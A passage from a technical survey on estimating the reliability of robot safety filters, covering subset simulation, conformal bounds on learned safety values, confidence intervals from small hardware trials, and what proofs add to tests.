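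*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes another approach, subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. For a robot hand near a table, the computer could first estimate how often the hand comes within 10 centimetres, then how often those runs come within 5 centimetres, and so on until contact. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the failure rate is one in a million. A thousand runs per stage give a rough estimate of that rate, while plain sampling would need about a million runs to see a single failure. The approach depends on near misses leading towards failures, so it could miss a foot that slips without warning or an isolated error in a neural network.

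Both methods need many more runs than anyone could perform on hardware, so their estimates describe the simulated robot.

### Conformal bounds on a learned safety value

Conformal prediction turns a learned safety value into one with a known error rate, without any assumptions about the network. An engineer could apply it to a critic as follows:

1. Draw 999 states at random from those the robot meets in use.
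2. Run the backup policy from each state and record the lowest value of h.
3. Subtract this from the critic's prediction to get the overestimate.
4. Take the tenth-largest overestimate and subtract it from all future predictions.

For a new state from the same source, the corrected prediction has at most a 1% chance of being too high. If the tenth-largest overestimate is 4 centimetres, the filter should rely on the backup policy only where the critic predicts a margin of at least 4 centimetres.

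The 1% is an average over all states. If only 2% of states lie near the edge of the safe set, where the filter matters, the critic could be wrong in half of them and still meet the bound. The bound also holds only if the new state comes from the same source as the 999, but a robot visits different states once the engineer changes its filter. It covers only the length of the recorded runs, so a failure could still come later. Conformal prediction also still needs large samples, because 999 runs cannot support an error rate below one in 1,000.

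### How little hardware evidence has statistics

Few of the hardware tests of learned or whole-body filters have enough trials for these methods. The table treats trials as independent, so its intervals are too narrow if failures cluster.

| Hardware test, with the safety method | Trials | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH, G1 pushed near boxes | Not stated | Not stated | None |
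| CBF-RL, G1 walking and climbing stairs | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| CoFiT with TWIST2, operator had to stop the G1 | 10 | 0 | 0–28% |
| Robot hand with motion capture, object dropped | 1,200 | 4 | 0.13–0.85% |
| Robot hand with wrist camera, object dropped | 1,200 | 46 | 2.9–5.1% |

The interval for CoFiT comes from a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) that lists every possible result of ten trials. Ten trials can still reveal a large difference. The operator had to stop five of ten trials without CoFiT and none with it. If both policies were equally likely to need stopping, all five stops would occur with the same policy only 3% of the time.

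The robot hand experiment by Chuang and colleagues has the best statistics. With the wrist camera, the filter's effect on the knife, lightbulb and rubber duck is far too large to be chance, but the fall in wineglass drops from 51 to 40 is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be chance. Even this test is short by industrial standards. If the hand had never dropped anything in its 13.3 hours, the test would have shown only that failures happen less than once every 4.4 hours.

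Small samples are common in robotics. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), manipulation studies usually use 10 to 60 trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. *Physical AI* notes that trials may be correlated if they share equipment or an operator, or are run without a break.

Better planning can get more information from the same robot time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol with 50 hardware trials per policy for each task and condition. The operator does not know which policy is running, and the policies take turns in random order from each starting arrangement. Trials can also be scored on a continuous scale. In one case the survey reports, this established a difference in 18 trials that would have taken 80 with pass-or-fail scores. For a safety filter, the score can be the lowest h in each trial, which distinguishes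 a comfortable miss from a narrow one. This shows which filter usually keeps more distance, but a filter with a better average could still have more of the rare, serious failures.

Researchers can also run real trials and simulations under the same conditions, compare the results to estimate the simulator's error, and use that estimate to correct many further simulations. This can reduce the number of hardware trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but gives no reduction when they are unrelated. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes confidence intervals intended to hold for any number of real trials, assuming that the tested conditions are a random sample of those the robot will face.

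Stopping a test as soon as the results look good invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each point. According to *Physical AI*, one such test for comparing policies needs up to 32% fewer trials than other methods of equal accuracy.

### What a proof adds to a test

On the unicycle, neither the high-penalty policies nor PS2-RL failed in 10,000 episodes. The test gives no reason to consider either safer, but PS2-RL's theorem is a reason to consider PS2-RL safer, because it also covers recoverable states that never came up in the test.

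However, the simulated unicycle obeyed the same equations that the filter used for its predictions. The filter's clean record is therefore not evidence that those equations are accurate, and running more episodes would not change that. The simulations do check whether the program carries out the mathematics correctly. The theorem assumes exact constraints, while the real solver stops at a small error tolerance or after 30 iterations. Such checks are worth making because model predictive shielding, which Yun and colleagues class as provably safe, broke the constraints in 2.2% of unicycle episodes.

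An engineer can use hardware tests to check the model itself without waiting for violations. If a barrier allows for errors of up to 0.2 metres per second squared in a cart's acceleration, the engineer can compare the predicted and measured acceleration at every step. At 50 steps a second, an hour of driving gives 180,000 comparisons, though neighbouring ones are closely related. Errors that often reach 0.19 are a clear warning, even if the cart has never come near the wall.

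The cart is safe as long as the error stays within 0.2 and the theorem's other conditions hold, so its failure rate from model errors is no higher than the rate at which the error exceeds 0.2. But the rule of three applies to that rate too. If the error stays within the limit for 100 hours, the true rate could still be as high as once every 33 hours. To claim a rate as low as those in the safety standards, the engineer needs a physical reason why the error cannot exceed 0.2, such as a limit on how much weight the cart can carry.
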